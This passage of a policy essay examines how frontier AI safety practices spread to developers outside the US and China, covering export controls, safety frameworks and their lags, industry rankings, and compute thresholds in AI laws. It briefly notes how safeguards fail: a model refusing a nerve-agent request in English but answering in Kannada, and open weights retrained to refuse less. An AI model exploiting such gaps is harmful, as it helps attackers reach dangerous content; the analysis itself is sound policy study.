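South Korea lost access along with everyone else, although it is an American ally. Within two days, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls for the country to build its own foundation model and use its position in the chip supply chain as leverage. A week after the order, *"AI 영토 뺏기면 기술 식민지"…'소버린 AI'에 사활 거는 이유* (심, 2026), a news report whose title warns of becoming a "technological colony", included an argument from Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and deputy prime minister, that a country without its own AI will end up depending on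 somebody else's.

*Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reported in July that fears over access had sped up Seoul's plans for a home-grown cybersecurity model to defend critical infrastructure. In August, Ha Jung-woo took over as the senior official on the president's AI strategy council. At his first press conference, he cited the June controls, said such restrictions could return at any time, and concluded that Korea must keep the ability to make frontier models (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). By October, the government was planning a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won, to start in March 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

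European reactions were similar. Euronews headed its coverage with the phrase "wake-up call" (*Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026). The European Commission complained of unequal treatment (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). By 17 June, France and Germany were calling for European AI sovereignty at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris (Euronews, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026).

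Much of this began before the order. Korea's national model project, the EU's €200 billion investment plan and Japan's subsidies for computing power were already under way. Mensch had made the same case in February, when Europeans were alarmed by President Trump's efforts to acquire Greenland. But the order turned a hypothetical risk into something that had happened to paying customers.

The lesson officials drew from the episode matters more for the spread of safety norms. The US government had acted because it thought someone could get past a model's safeguards. In response, Ha talked about closing the gap with the frontier and joining the leading group, and named slow permits for data centres as an obstacle to remove. Ha is not reported as saying that Korean models of similar ability would need better safeguards than Anthropic's, which an official in Seoul could also have concluded. The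 news report is short and may leave things out, so it is weak evidence about Ha's views on safety, but it does show that catching up came first.

Full independence may not be an option for most governments anyway. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) cites an earlier Brookings finding that most countries cannot build every layer of AI themselves, from chips to models, and would do better to spread their dependence across several suppliers. In New Delhi, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had offered a cheaper kind of sovereignty, in which countries build on American technology. A country that accepts this offer gets its safety practices from the supplier along with the model, and the June order made accepting look riskier.

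### The leading laboratories' retreat from pausing

The norm that late developers might copy has changed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities outran the company's safeguards. The third version, of February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The company still foresees delaying a model, but mainly if it believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

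OpenAI had already loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revised version lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

The Seoul pledge is stricter than either policy on this point. In the text AGORA reproduces, signatories promise to withhold a model whose risks stay above the thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do.

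A developer in Abu Dhabi that writes its first safety framework in late 2026 could therefore follow the leaders closely and still have a weaker halt condition than if it had copied them in 2023. It could also borrow their reasoning and argue that if Anthropic, with some of the best models in the world, can't reasonably pause alone, a company a year behind can hardly be expected to.

This borrowing only partly works. Anthropic worries that pausing would hand control of the frontier to less careful rivals. A developer a year behind doesn't control the pace of the frontier, so if it paused, it would lose sales and perhaps state support, but no influence over how fast everyone else moves. The excuse also applies only to pausing, since neither revision gives a newcomer a reason to skip the tests or leave the weights unprotected.

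### What a late developer can still adopt

Late developers do have one advantage, because others have already done much of the hard work. Anthropic and OpenAI had to invent capability thresholds and argue over where to put them, but a company in Seoul can read the result in an afternoon. It can also start testing with a small set of published questions. If Anthropic and its partners publish their common score for jailbreaks, anyone can use that too.

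Some safety work has to be repeated for each model. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. A Korean developer can copy the method, but somebody still has to put in the hours testing the Korean model. Anthropic also doubts that any provider can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A Korean cybersecurity model as capable as Mythos would therefore present the South Korean government with the same problem that led the US government to issue its order.

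National independence can even be a reason to adopt some of the practices. A government that regards a model as a strategic asset should want to stop other governments from stealing it, so securing the weights fits its aims well unless they are open. It can also have its own AI safety institute do the outside review. Bae and Ha objected to depending on foreigners for access, and testing in Seoul doesn't create that dependence.

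Customers may also ask for safety, but they won't necessarily ask about biological weapons. Cohere, for example, sells to businesses. At the Paris summit in February 2025, its vice president of research, Sara Hooker, described the company's voluntary report on its AI risks. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, she said Cohere had concentrated on privacy, security and multilingual impact, while others were more focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks". A bank that buys Cohere's models has good reason to care about leaked customer data. It gains little from knowing whether the model could help a stranger grow a pathogen, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Commercial demand is therefore likely to spread data protection and defences against hackers much further than tests for catastrophic abilities.

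### What the New Delhi signatories promised

Hooker's remark suggests a different objection, that the norms may focus on the wrong dangers for the places where developers outside the hubs work. This objection would hold even if those developers had plenty of time and money.

The international AI summits have moved in that direction. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how they began with a discussion of existential risk at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, broadened at Seoul and Paris, and centred on AI's real-world impact by New Delhi. Brookings attributes the shift to a widespread wish to share in AI and a fear of being excluded by high costs, regulatory barriers or systems that don't suit local needs.

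On 19 February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) names four Indian participants: Sarvam, BharatGen, the voice-AI company Gnani.ai and the developer Soket. A longer list from the consultancy The Asia Group (2026) adds Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere.

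The companies made two voluntary promises. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The Asia Group gives the deadline as the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, adds that companies may share the data directly or through international collaborations. The second is to work with governments and local groups on evaluating AI in neglected languages and cultural settings, with a free choice of tools and methods.

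Neither promise deals with severe risks. The difference from the Seoul pledge is plain when the eight Seoul undertakings are set beside them.

| Seoul, May 2024 | Nearest equivalent in New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assess severe risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Evaluate how well systems work across languages and cultures |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | None |
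| Keep risks below the thresholds, including by securing unreleased weights | None |
| Decide in advance what to do at a threshold, including not developing or deploying the model | None |
| Keep improving the ability to do all this | Develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for neglected languages |
| Assign responsibility and resources inside the company | None |
| Report publicly on how the company carries out the pledge | Publish usage statistics, with progress reports expected through the Hiroshima process, a G7 scheme for voluntary disclosure |
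| Explain what part outsiders play, if any | Work with governments and local groups on evaluations |

The New Delhi text calls for more involvement from outsiders than the Seoul text did. The usage statistics are also new and could be useful to researchers, because companies otherwise keep most of that information private.

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed dangers from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever". The official outcome included none of this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive. He called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped that binding agreements would follow.

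The omission changes little for the seven foreign companies, because all of them had signed the Seoul pledge and the New Delhi pledge didn't replace it. It matters more for the four Indian developers, none of which was an original Seoul signatory. They have now joined an international pledge with "frontier" in its name without promising to test for any catastrophic ability. But the omission is better evidence of the summit host's priorities than of theirs, since nobody has reported that the four were offered a stricter text and refused it.

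### The arguments from cost and local fit

ITIF, a think tank that opposes the spread of EU rules, argues that those rules hold back innovation in poorer countries. The economic case for this rests on fixed costs. If a basic safety programme costs $3 million a year, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with $30 billion in revenue and 10 per cent for a start-up with $30 million. An uplift trial needs about as many novices for a small company's model as for a large company's, and a start-up in Bengaluru may have to pay San Francisco salaries to the few people who know how to run one.

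The money also has other uses. Vaishnaw wants AI in Indian healthcare, farming, education and public services. If a model gives a farmer the wrong pesticide dose in Marathi, a test for help with biological weapons won't reveal it. A start-up that can afford only one test might reasonably choose to check for errors like the wrong dose, which its users are likely to encounter soon.

Critics of exported rules conclude from this that small developers need lighter duties. The case for lighter duties is strong when it concerns paperwork or models well short of the frontier, which the Seoul pledge largely leaves out already. It is much weaker if "small" refers to the company. A team of twenty people can build a derivative model nearly as capable as the open-weight original, and a duty based on revenue or staff numbers would not cover them. Basing the duty on the model's capabilities would cover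 that team and still exempt a start-up making a modest translation model.

### Why local priorities don't remove the need for severe-risk tests

A pathogen that someone makes with help from a model in Bengaluru can spread to Lagos or London, and malware spreads faster. Indians would be at risk too, and no less so because the model was built in India. This shared danger is a good reply to the claim that catastrophic risk is only a Californian worry, though it doesn't settle who should pay for safety tests. If the whole world benefits from a test, a poor country has a fair case for asking richer ones to share the cost, for instance by lending evaluators or giving away tests.

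The distinction between local harms and severe ones also doesn't hold for language. A model might refuse to help with a nerve agent when asked in English but answer when asked in Kannada. A developer that tests only in English would record the model as safe, but anyone with a translation tool could find the gap, wherever they live.

A model that barely understands Kannada poses little danger of this kind, because its answers would be useless. But developers like Sarvam aim to remove that limitation. The Asia Group reports that Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, released at the summit, supports complex reasoning and 22 Indian languages. As such models improve in those languages, it matters more whether they also refuse harmful requests in them.

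The New Delhi promise on multilingual testing leaves the choice of methods open, so it could cover safety, but a signatory could also keep it by checking only grammar and cultural knowledge. To test safety, a developer would have to include dangerous requests among the questions it translates.

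## What developers outside the hubs have published, and how late

By the end of 2025, six companies based outside the United States and China had signed the Seoul pledge. Three of them (Naver, G42 and Cohere) had published a safety framework, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) had not, and Samsung had published a different kind of document. Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company follows it, but outsiders can tell when it was published, so publication is the best available measure of how late these developers are.

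### Which signatories had published by December 2025

METR's web page *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what the signatories have published. The December 2025 copy covers all twenty of them. They are sorted below by headquarters.

| Headquarters | Framework published | No framework counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI | 9 of 11 |
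| Outside the US and China | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral, Samsung, TII | 3 of 6 |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI | 0 of 3 |

Google DeepMind works mainly in London but counts as American here because of its parent company. The American row also includes a few companies outside the Bay Area, such as IBM in New York.

The gap between the first two rows may be due to chance, because the groups are so small. If the twelve publishers were distributed at random among the seventeen companies in those rows, the six companies in the second row would include three or fewer publishers about one time in five. The Chinese result is starker. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the main suppliers of open weights, had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

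Samsung and IBM have both published documents about AI safety. IBM's summarises how the company already governs its AI, and METR doesn't count it because it isn't the framework for managing severe risks that the pledge asked for. Samsung's "on-device AI Safety Framework" is for AI that runs on a phone or other gadget instead of in a data centre. METR mentions it separately without giving a reason, but a model small enough for a phone is very different from the systems the pledge was about. In a study done at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues list neither company among the publishers or among the signatories that failed to publish.

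Three of six is a fair count for the second row, but it depends on this rule. Counting Samsung would make it four. A stricter reading could make it two, because Cohere's framework also differs noticeably from what the pledge described. According to METR, the risks the framework covers are malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

### How late each developer was

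Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, so counting from that month shows how far behind Anthropic a company was. The delay is shorter when counted from the Seoul pledge of May 2024, because it then includes only the time a company took to do what it had promised.

METR (2025) included the frameworks of Naver, G42 and Cohere in its March 2025 comparison, which sets an upper limit on how late they were. For companies without a framework, the last date someone checked and found none sets a lower limit. For Mistral, that date is 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest ranking of AI companies.

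| Developer | Framework, and date of the evidence | Lag from September 2023 | Lag from the Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Published by March 2025 | 18 months at most | 10 months at most |
| G42 | Published by March 2025 | 18 months at most | 10 months at most |
| Cohere | Published by March 2025 | 18 months at most | 10 months at most |
| Samsung | On-device document only, December 2025 | 27 months and counting | 19 months and counting |
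| TII | None, December 2025 | 27 months and counting | 19 months and counting |
| Mistral | None, June 2026 | 33 months and counting | 25 months and counting |
| LG, SK Telecom, Upstage, Sakana, Sarvam, BharatGen, MBZUAI | Not signatories, so METR's list doesn't cover them | Unknown | Made no pledge |

The lags are counted in calendar months, so they can be off by a few weeks. "And counting" means the company had not published as of the last check. TII or Samsung may have published in 2026, in which case their lags ended then.

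Naver, G42 and Cohere were not obviously slower than most of the American companies. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The March 2025 edition added nine frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, so these large companies have the same upper limit of 18 months as the three from Seoul, Abu Dhabi and Toronto. (xAI's was still a draft.)

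The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. Signatories had promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and METR's list grew from three frameworks to twelve between August 2024 and March 2025. The December 2025 edition has the same twelve companies. In the cascades that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, each new adopter increases the pressure on the rest, so a slow start should lead to a rush. Here the rush came first, and the companies that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure afterwards. Mistral, which is based in Paris, had still not published by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

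Alongside its list, METR offers an example for developers that haven't reached the frontier, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, and invites laboratories to contact it for help. Lack of a template is therefore not a good explanation for the delay.

### Why the simple average is too low

Someone who wanted a single figure for the lag outside the hubs might average the companies that have published. Using the latest possible date for each, the average from September 2023 is:

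(18 + 18 + 18) ÷ 3 = 18 months

This leaves out every company that is still late, and those are the ones with the longest lags. Adding Samsung, TII and Mistral, each with the time it had already taken when someone last checked, gives:

(18 + 18 + 18 + 27 + 27 + 33) ÷ 6 = 23.5 months

The same correction raises the average, counted from the Seoul pledge, from 10 months to 15.5. Even the higher figures understate the group's delay, because they treat the three late companies as if they had published on the day of the last check. If Naver, G42 and Cohere published well before March 2025, both averages fall, but the difference between them grows.

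Statisticians call an unfinished wait like this a censored observation. The median wait can't be calculated here, as it often can with censored data, because it requires more than half the group to have finished and exactly half has. The dates show only that three of the six companies published within 18 months of Anthropic and the other three have taken at least 27 months.

The seven developers in the last row are a bigger gap in the evidence. METR's list covers only signatories, so companies missing from it, such as LG and Sakana, may still have published frameworks. It is hard to guess whether the true lag is longer or shorter than the measured one. Companies that sign a pledge are probably keener on safety frameworks than companies that don't, which would make the true lag longer, but a developer that published early without signing anything would make it shorter.

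The leaders have also kept rewriting the original norm, so a lag counted from 2023 wrongly treats it as fixed. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them from 2026. By December 2025 METR had recorded a revision date for four companies, all of them American. The twelve companies with published frameworks had all promised to update them, but METR gave no revision date for Naver, G42 or Cohere.

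### What the three frameworks contain

METR checks each framework for nine elements. G42's has all nine, Naver's has five and Cohere's has four.

| Element | G42 | Naver | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | No | No |
| Security for model weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safeguards at deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | No |
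| Full elicitation in tests | Yes | No | No |
| Timing and frequency of tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A process for updating the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The nine American publishers average just under eight of the nine elements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have all nine, xAI has six, and NVIDIA has five, the same number as Naver.

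Suppose G42, Naver and Cohere, the three companies outside the hubs, each find that a new model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. G42's framework sets capability thresholds for offensive cybersecurity and biological weapons, so it would require stronger safeguards, and it has conditions for stopping if they aren't ready. Naver has conditions for holding back a release, but it has no capability threshold, so it hasn't said in advance what level of ability would trigger them. Cohere has committed to guard the weights and apply safeguards, and its framework covers malware, but METR found no condition under which it would delay the model.

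Cohere's managers could still decide to delay it. But because the passage is missing, nobody would have to explain a decision to go ahead, and an employee or customer who objected would have no company rule to point to.

Naver has said when it will test, but METR found no commitment to full elicitation. This omission could matter even earlier, because weak tests could miss the model's ability to break into the network.

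Lags can also be longer when measured by the individual elements of a framework instead of its publication date. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a commitment to pause training. Naver and Cohere had both published frameworks long before December 2025, but by METR's count neither had a condition for halting development by then, which put them at least 27 months behind on that practice.

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much each framework commits its company to. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on every criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (exemplary). Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process.

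| | Overall score | Best heading | Worst heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest of twelve) | 34% | Governance, 49% | Analysis, 21% |
| G42 | 24% | Governance, 38% | Identification, 17% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | | |
| Naver | 10% | Governance, 18% | Identification and analysis, 7% |
| Cohere (lowest of twelve) | 8% | Treatment, 12% | Analysis, 5% |

G42 came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Google DeepMind. That is a striking result for an Abu Dhabi company, but a major caveat is that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses. An organisation that grades a document it advised on will tend to find what it is looking for, even if its graders are scrupulous. METR, which mentions no such role, also found G42's framework complete, but its checklist is much easier to satisfy.

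The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational, and a company that copied the best passage on every point from its peers would still score only 54 per cent. G42's score of 24 per cent is therefore reasonably consistent with its framework containing all nine elements. On the study's scale, 25 per cent means a framework partly addresses a point but gives few details.

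Cohere ranks last partly because its framework is thinly drafted and partly because the company disagrees about which risks to cover. The framework rejects radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, because the research is "limited in [its] methodological maturity and transparency". Sara Hooker gave a similar view in Paris. Cohere at least states its reason, while most of the twelve companies give none for the risks they leave out. Readers who share Cohere's doubts will think the score too harsh. But those doubts don't explain why the framework has no halt condition, since a company could promise to hold back a model that writes dangerous malware whatever it believes about self-replication.

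### Mistral's last place in the AI Safety Index

Mistral has no framework to score, but it appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the ranking mentioned above. The summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds people), governance, and information sharing. The institute gathered public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about on the American university scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. A company's score is the average of its six area grades.

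| Company | Score | Published framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No |

Mistral failed five of the index's six areas and got a D- in the sixth, information sharing. No company did well, and even Anthropic earned only a C+. The reviewers noted that none had run uplift trials on the flagship models in the index.

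Every company that answered the survey scored higher than every company that didn't, though Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers also supplied evidence for others, such as whistleblower protection. Some of the pattern must therefore come from willingness to talk to the institute. Companies with good practices may also be more willing to describe them. The scores can't separate these explanations, and the institute says it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

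The publisher is a campaigning organisation with strong views on extreme risks, and some indicators reflect those views. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. The index criticises Mistral's leaders for playing down such risks, so the company loses marks for an opinion, regardless of its engineering. However, the institute left the grading to outside reviewers it had chosen. Mistral also failed on current harms, an area that draws on safety benchmarks from Stanford and elsewhere that have little to do with views on superintelligence.

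Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI all received an F, and being in that bottom group means more than which of them came last. Not every reviewer graded every area, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a different panel would have ranked the three in another order.

Mistral is the only developer from outside the hubs in the index, which is the index's biggest limit for judging such developers. The institute chose companies mainly by the strength of their models and wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its results therefore don't cover Naver, G42, Cohere, TII or the seven non-signatories. Mistral's score shouldn't be treated as typical of them, especially since the two American and Chinese companies just above it did almost as badly. The index is also not fully independent of Stelling and colleagues' study, because it borrows SaferAI's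 indicators and evidence on safety frameworks.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers products instead of companies. It uses information developers had made public by the end of 2025 to document 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files with limited supervision. It records a reference to a safety framework for 15 of the agents and no framework documentation for 10.

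American companies made 21 of the agents and Chinese companies made five. Two more came from Germany, one from Norway and one from the Cayman Islands. Only one of the Chinese agents, Z.ai's, had a framework by this count. None of the thirteen developers in the table of lags appears in the index, although a company could meet its test of importance by having signed the Seoul pledge or by being worth a billion dollars. Presumably their products failed another test, such as doing general tasks with little setup, or the search missed them.

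People use the word "framework" loosely. Staufer and colleagues say Z.ai has a safety framework, while the Future of Life Institute says it has none. Their agent index counts general statements of principle, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, as well as policies with thresholds for severe risks. By that standard, IBM's governance summary might well have counted too. A figure for the share of developers "with a safety framework" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which kind.

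Language is another likely source of error. Two native Chinese speakers checked the index's coverage of Chinese frameworks, but Staufer and colleagues warn that the index may omit documents in other languages. They could easily have overlooked a policy that LG, SK Telecom or Upstage published only in Korean, or one that Sakana published only in Japanese.

The same index gives a rough idea of how far developers' practices can differ from what they publish. Developers disclosed internal safety results for only five of the 30 agents. Since 15 agents came with a framework, at least ten had a framework but no published results. Most of these are American products, so the problem isn't unique to latecomers.

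### When published rules and practice diverge

Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, a leading American company. It had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. A draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published the month after the model, no longer included the thresholds.

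Outsiders could catch this because xAI had put a promise in writing. When a company publishes a framework, they can compare its promises with its later conduct, and compare successive versions to see when it has loosened them. The Future of Life Institute used such comparisons to show that Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all weakened their pledges to pause. Outsiders can't make these comparisons for a developer that has never published a framework.

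Mistral does the reverse, testing its models without publishing a framework. On 6 October 2026 it released a preview of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, and said it would withhold the weights until the end of the month. In the meantime, Mistral said, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would probe the model for weaknesses. It gave them a version with reduced moderation and extra hacking abilities. This is good practice, because the ordinary filters would keep testers from finding out what the model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also test versions with fewer refusals, which the Future of Life Institute counts in their favour.

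Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model on 29 October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). By Mistral's own measurement, the released model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate among the open models the company compared. Mistral also offers Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images for harmful content. A rating based only on published frameworks would not count the open weights, the refusal rate or Shieldstral.

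The refusal figure is only partly reassuring, because about one malicious request in 29 gets through and people who have the weights can train the model to refuse less. A model that refuses can also still have dangerous abilities. Mistral advertises Large 4 as one of the strongest models in the world for cybersecurity and says it can reproduce real software flaws that some American models refuse to work on. Mistral argues, correctly, that defenders need a model that will do this work. But in G42's framework, the ability to help attackers is a reason for extra safeguards, and Mistral has published no equivalent that would let outsiders see how it weighed the benefit to defenders against the risk of helping attackers.

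Mistral kept training Large 4 for three weeks after the preview, which improved its coding and cybersecurity scores, so the model that partners started testing on 6 October differed slightly from the one the public received. A framework that covered the timing of tests would specify how much further training calls for a new round. Mistral may well have tested the final version thoroughly, but outsiders have no published rule to check that against and no way to know what result would have made the company withhold the weights.

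Mistral's leadership has shown little interest in reassuring its critics. Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'* that in September 2026 Arthur Mensch described the American debate about AI safety as a cover for rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral would not slow down. The EU's regulators may see more than the public does, because a company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has to supply a framework to the Commission's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain.

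## Whether safety laws reach developers below the frontier

The EU, South Korea, California and New York now each have a law requiring some of the practices that began as voluntary promises by the leading laboratories. All four laws reserve their strictest safety duties for the most capable models, which they identify by training compute, so a developer a year or two behind the leaders may have very few duties under any of them.

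### What the four laws require

| | EU AI Act | Korea's AI Basic Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of systemic-risk models | Developers of "high-performance" AI | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | As in California |
| Threshold | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus two other tests | Above 10^26 FLOP; "large" means yearly revenue over $500 million | As in California |
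| Main safety duties | Evaluate models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | Manage risks throughout the model's life, report incidents within 24 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework (large developers), report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| Foreign developers | Covered if they offer the model in the EU | Covered if their AI may affect users in Korea | No exemption, and no clause on how far the law reaches abroad | Covered if they develop, deploy or operate the model even partly in New York |
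| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,300) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The EU has the lowest threshold, set by Article 51 of the AI Act (text on ai-act-law.eu), and the Commission can also designate models below it on other grounds. Providers of models covered either way must address risks of large-scale harm. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, manipulation of people, damage to basic rights and AI that escapes human control. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August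 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

South Korea's duties are detailed but cover far fewer models. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act covers safety, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's official index (2026), and the 10^26 compute figure comes from the accompanying decree, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). Eichen, writing for the privacy association IAPP, explains that the duties apply only to a system that reaches the compute figure, represents state-of-the-art technology, and has the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. The developer must then have a group independent of its development and business teams assess the risks, and must update its record of them every quarter.

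The second of those tests could exempt a late developer from any obligation under Korean law, however much computing power it had used, because a model that trails the leaders by a year is arguably not state of the art.

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and later signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Under both laws, a large developer's framework must cover capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. Neither law requires a halt condition. But a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes its published promises enforceable and also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

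The $500 million revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. LG AI Research belongs to a conglomerate that easily exceeds the threshold, but an independent start-up with an equally capable model might not. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP still has to publish a basic report with each new model and report critical incidents, but the fines in both laws apply only to large developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* exempts only New York universities doing AI research, so MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi would not qualify.

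Under both American laws, "catastrophic risk" excludes harm from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. A late developer therefore can't defend a model that explains how to make a nerve agent by pointing out that an older American model explains it too.

The dates suggest that these laws did not cause the frameworks published so far. Naver, G42 and Cohere had all published theirs at least five months before the first safety duties applied, and METR's list gained no new publishers when the EU's duties began in August 2025. Some companies may have acted early because they expected the EU rules, but the Seoul deadline fits the dates better.

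### How large a model has to be

By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 70 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens takes:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of South Korea's. One Emirati and one Korean model come out even lower by the same calculation, based on the sizes their developers gave at release.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
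|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 50% | 5% |
| TII's Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 38% | 4% |
| LG's EXAONE 4.0 (2025) | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 27% | 3% |

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. LG's K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion per token, so counting all of them would overestimate the compute tenfold. The model would have to be trained on roughly 72 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, about five times as many as LG used for EXAONE 4.0.

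These sums cover only the main training run, so the true totals are somewhat higher. California and New York also count any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models include an annex on how to count training compute.

A national project with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in under twelve days and the Korean threshold of 10^26 in about 116. A government that has paid for that many chips can easily spare them for twelve days. Using them all on a single model for nearly four months is a much bigger decision, especially when universities and start-ups are waiting to use them.

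### What the thresholds catch now

South Korean officials presented the safety duties as a world first. But when the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met its criteria, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). A model has to meet all three tests, so some could still have passed 10^26 FLOP. The Asia Business Daily had reported in September 2025 that no model had yet reached that compute figure, though the government expected some to soon.

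Even if a model did qualify, enforcement would be light for now. During a grace period of at least a year, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, mentions exceptions for serious social harm such as loss of life. After the grace period, a company pays a fine only if it ignores an order to correct the problem, and the maximum fine is less than many engineers earn in a year.

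10^26 FLOP doesn't mark the frontier either. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less compute than that to train. Three of the four laws use this figure, so on compute alone they would leave out some of the best models in the world.

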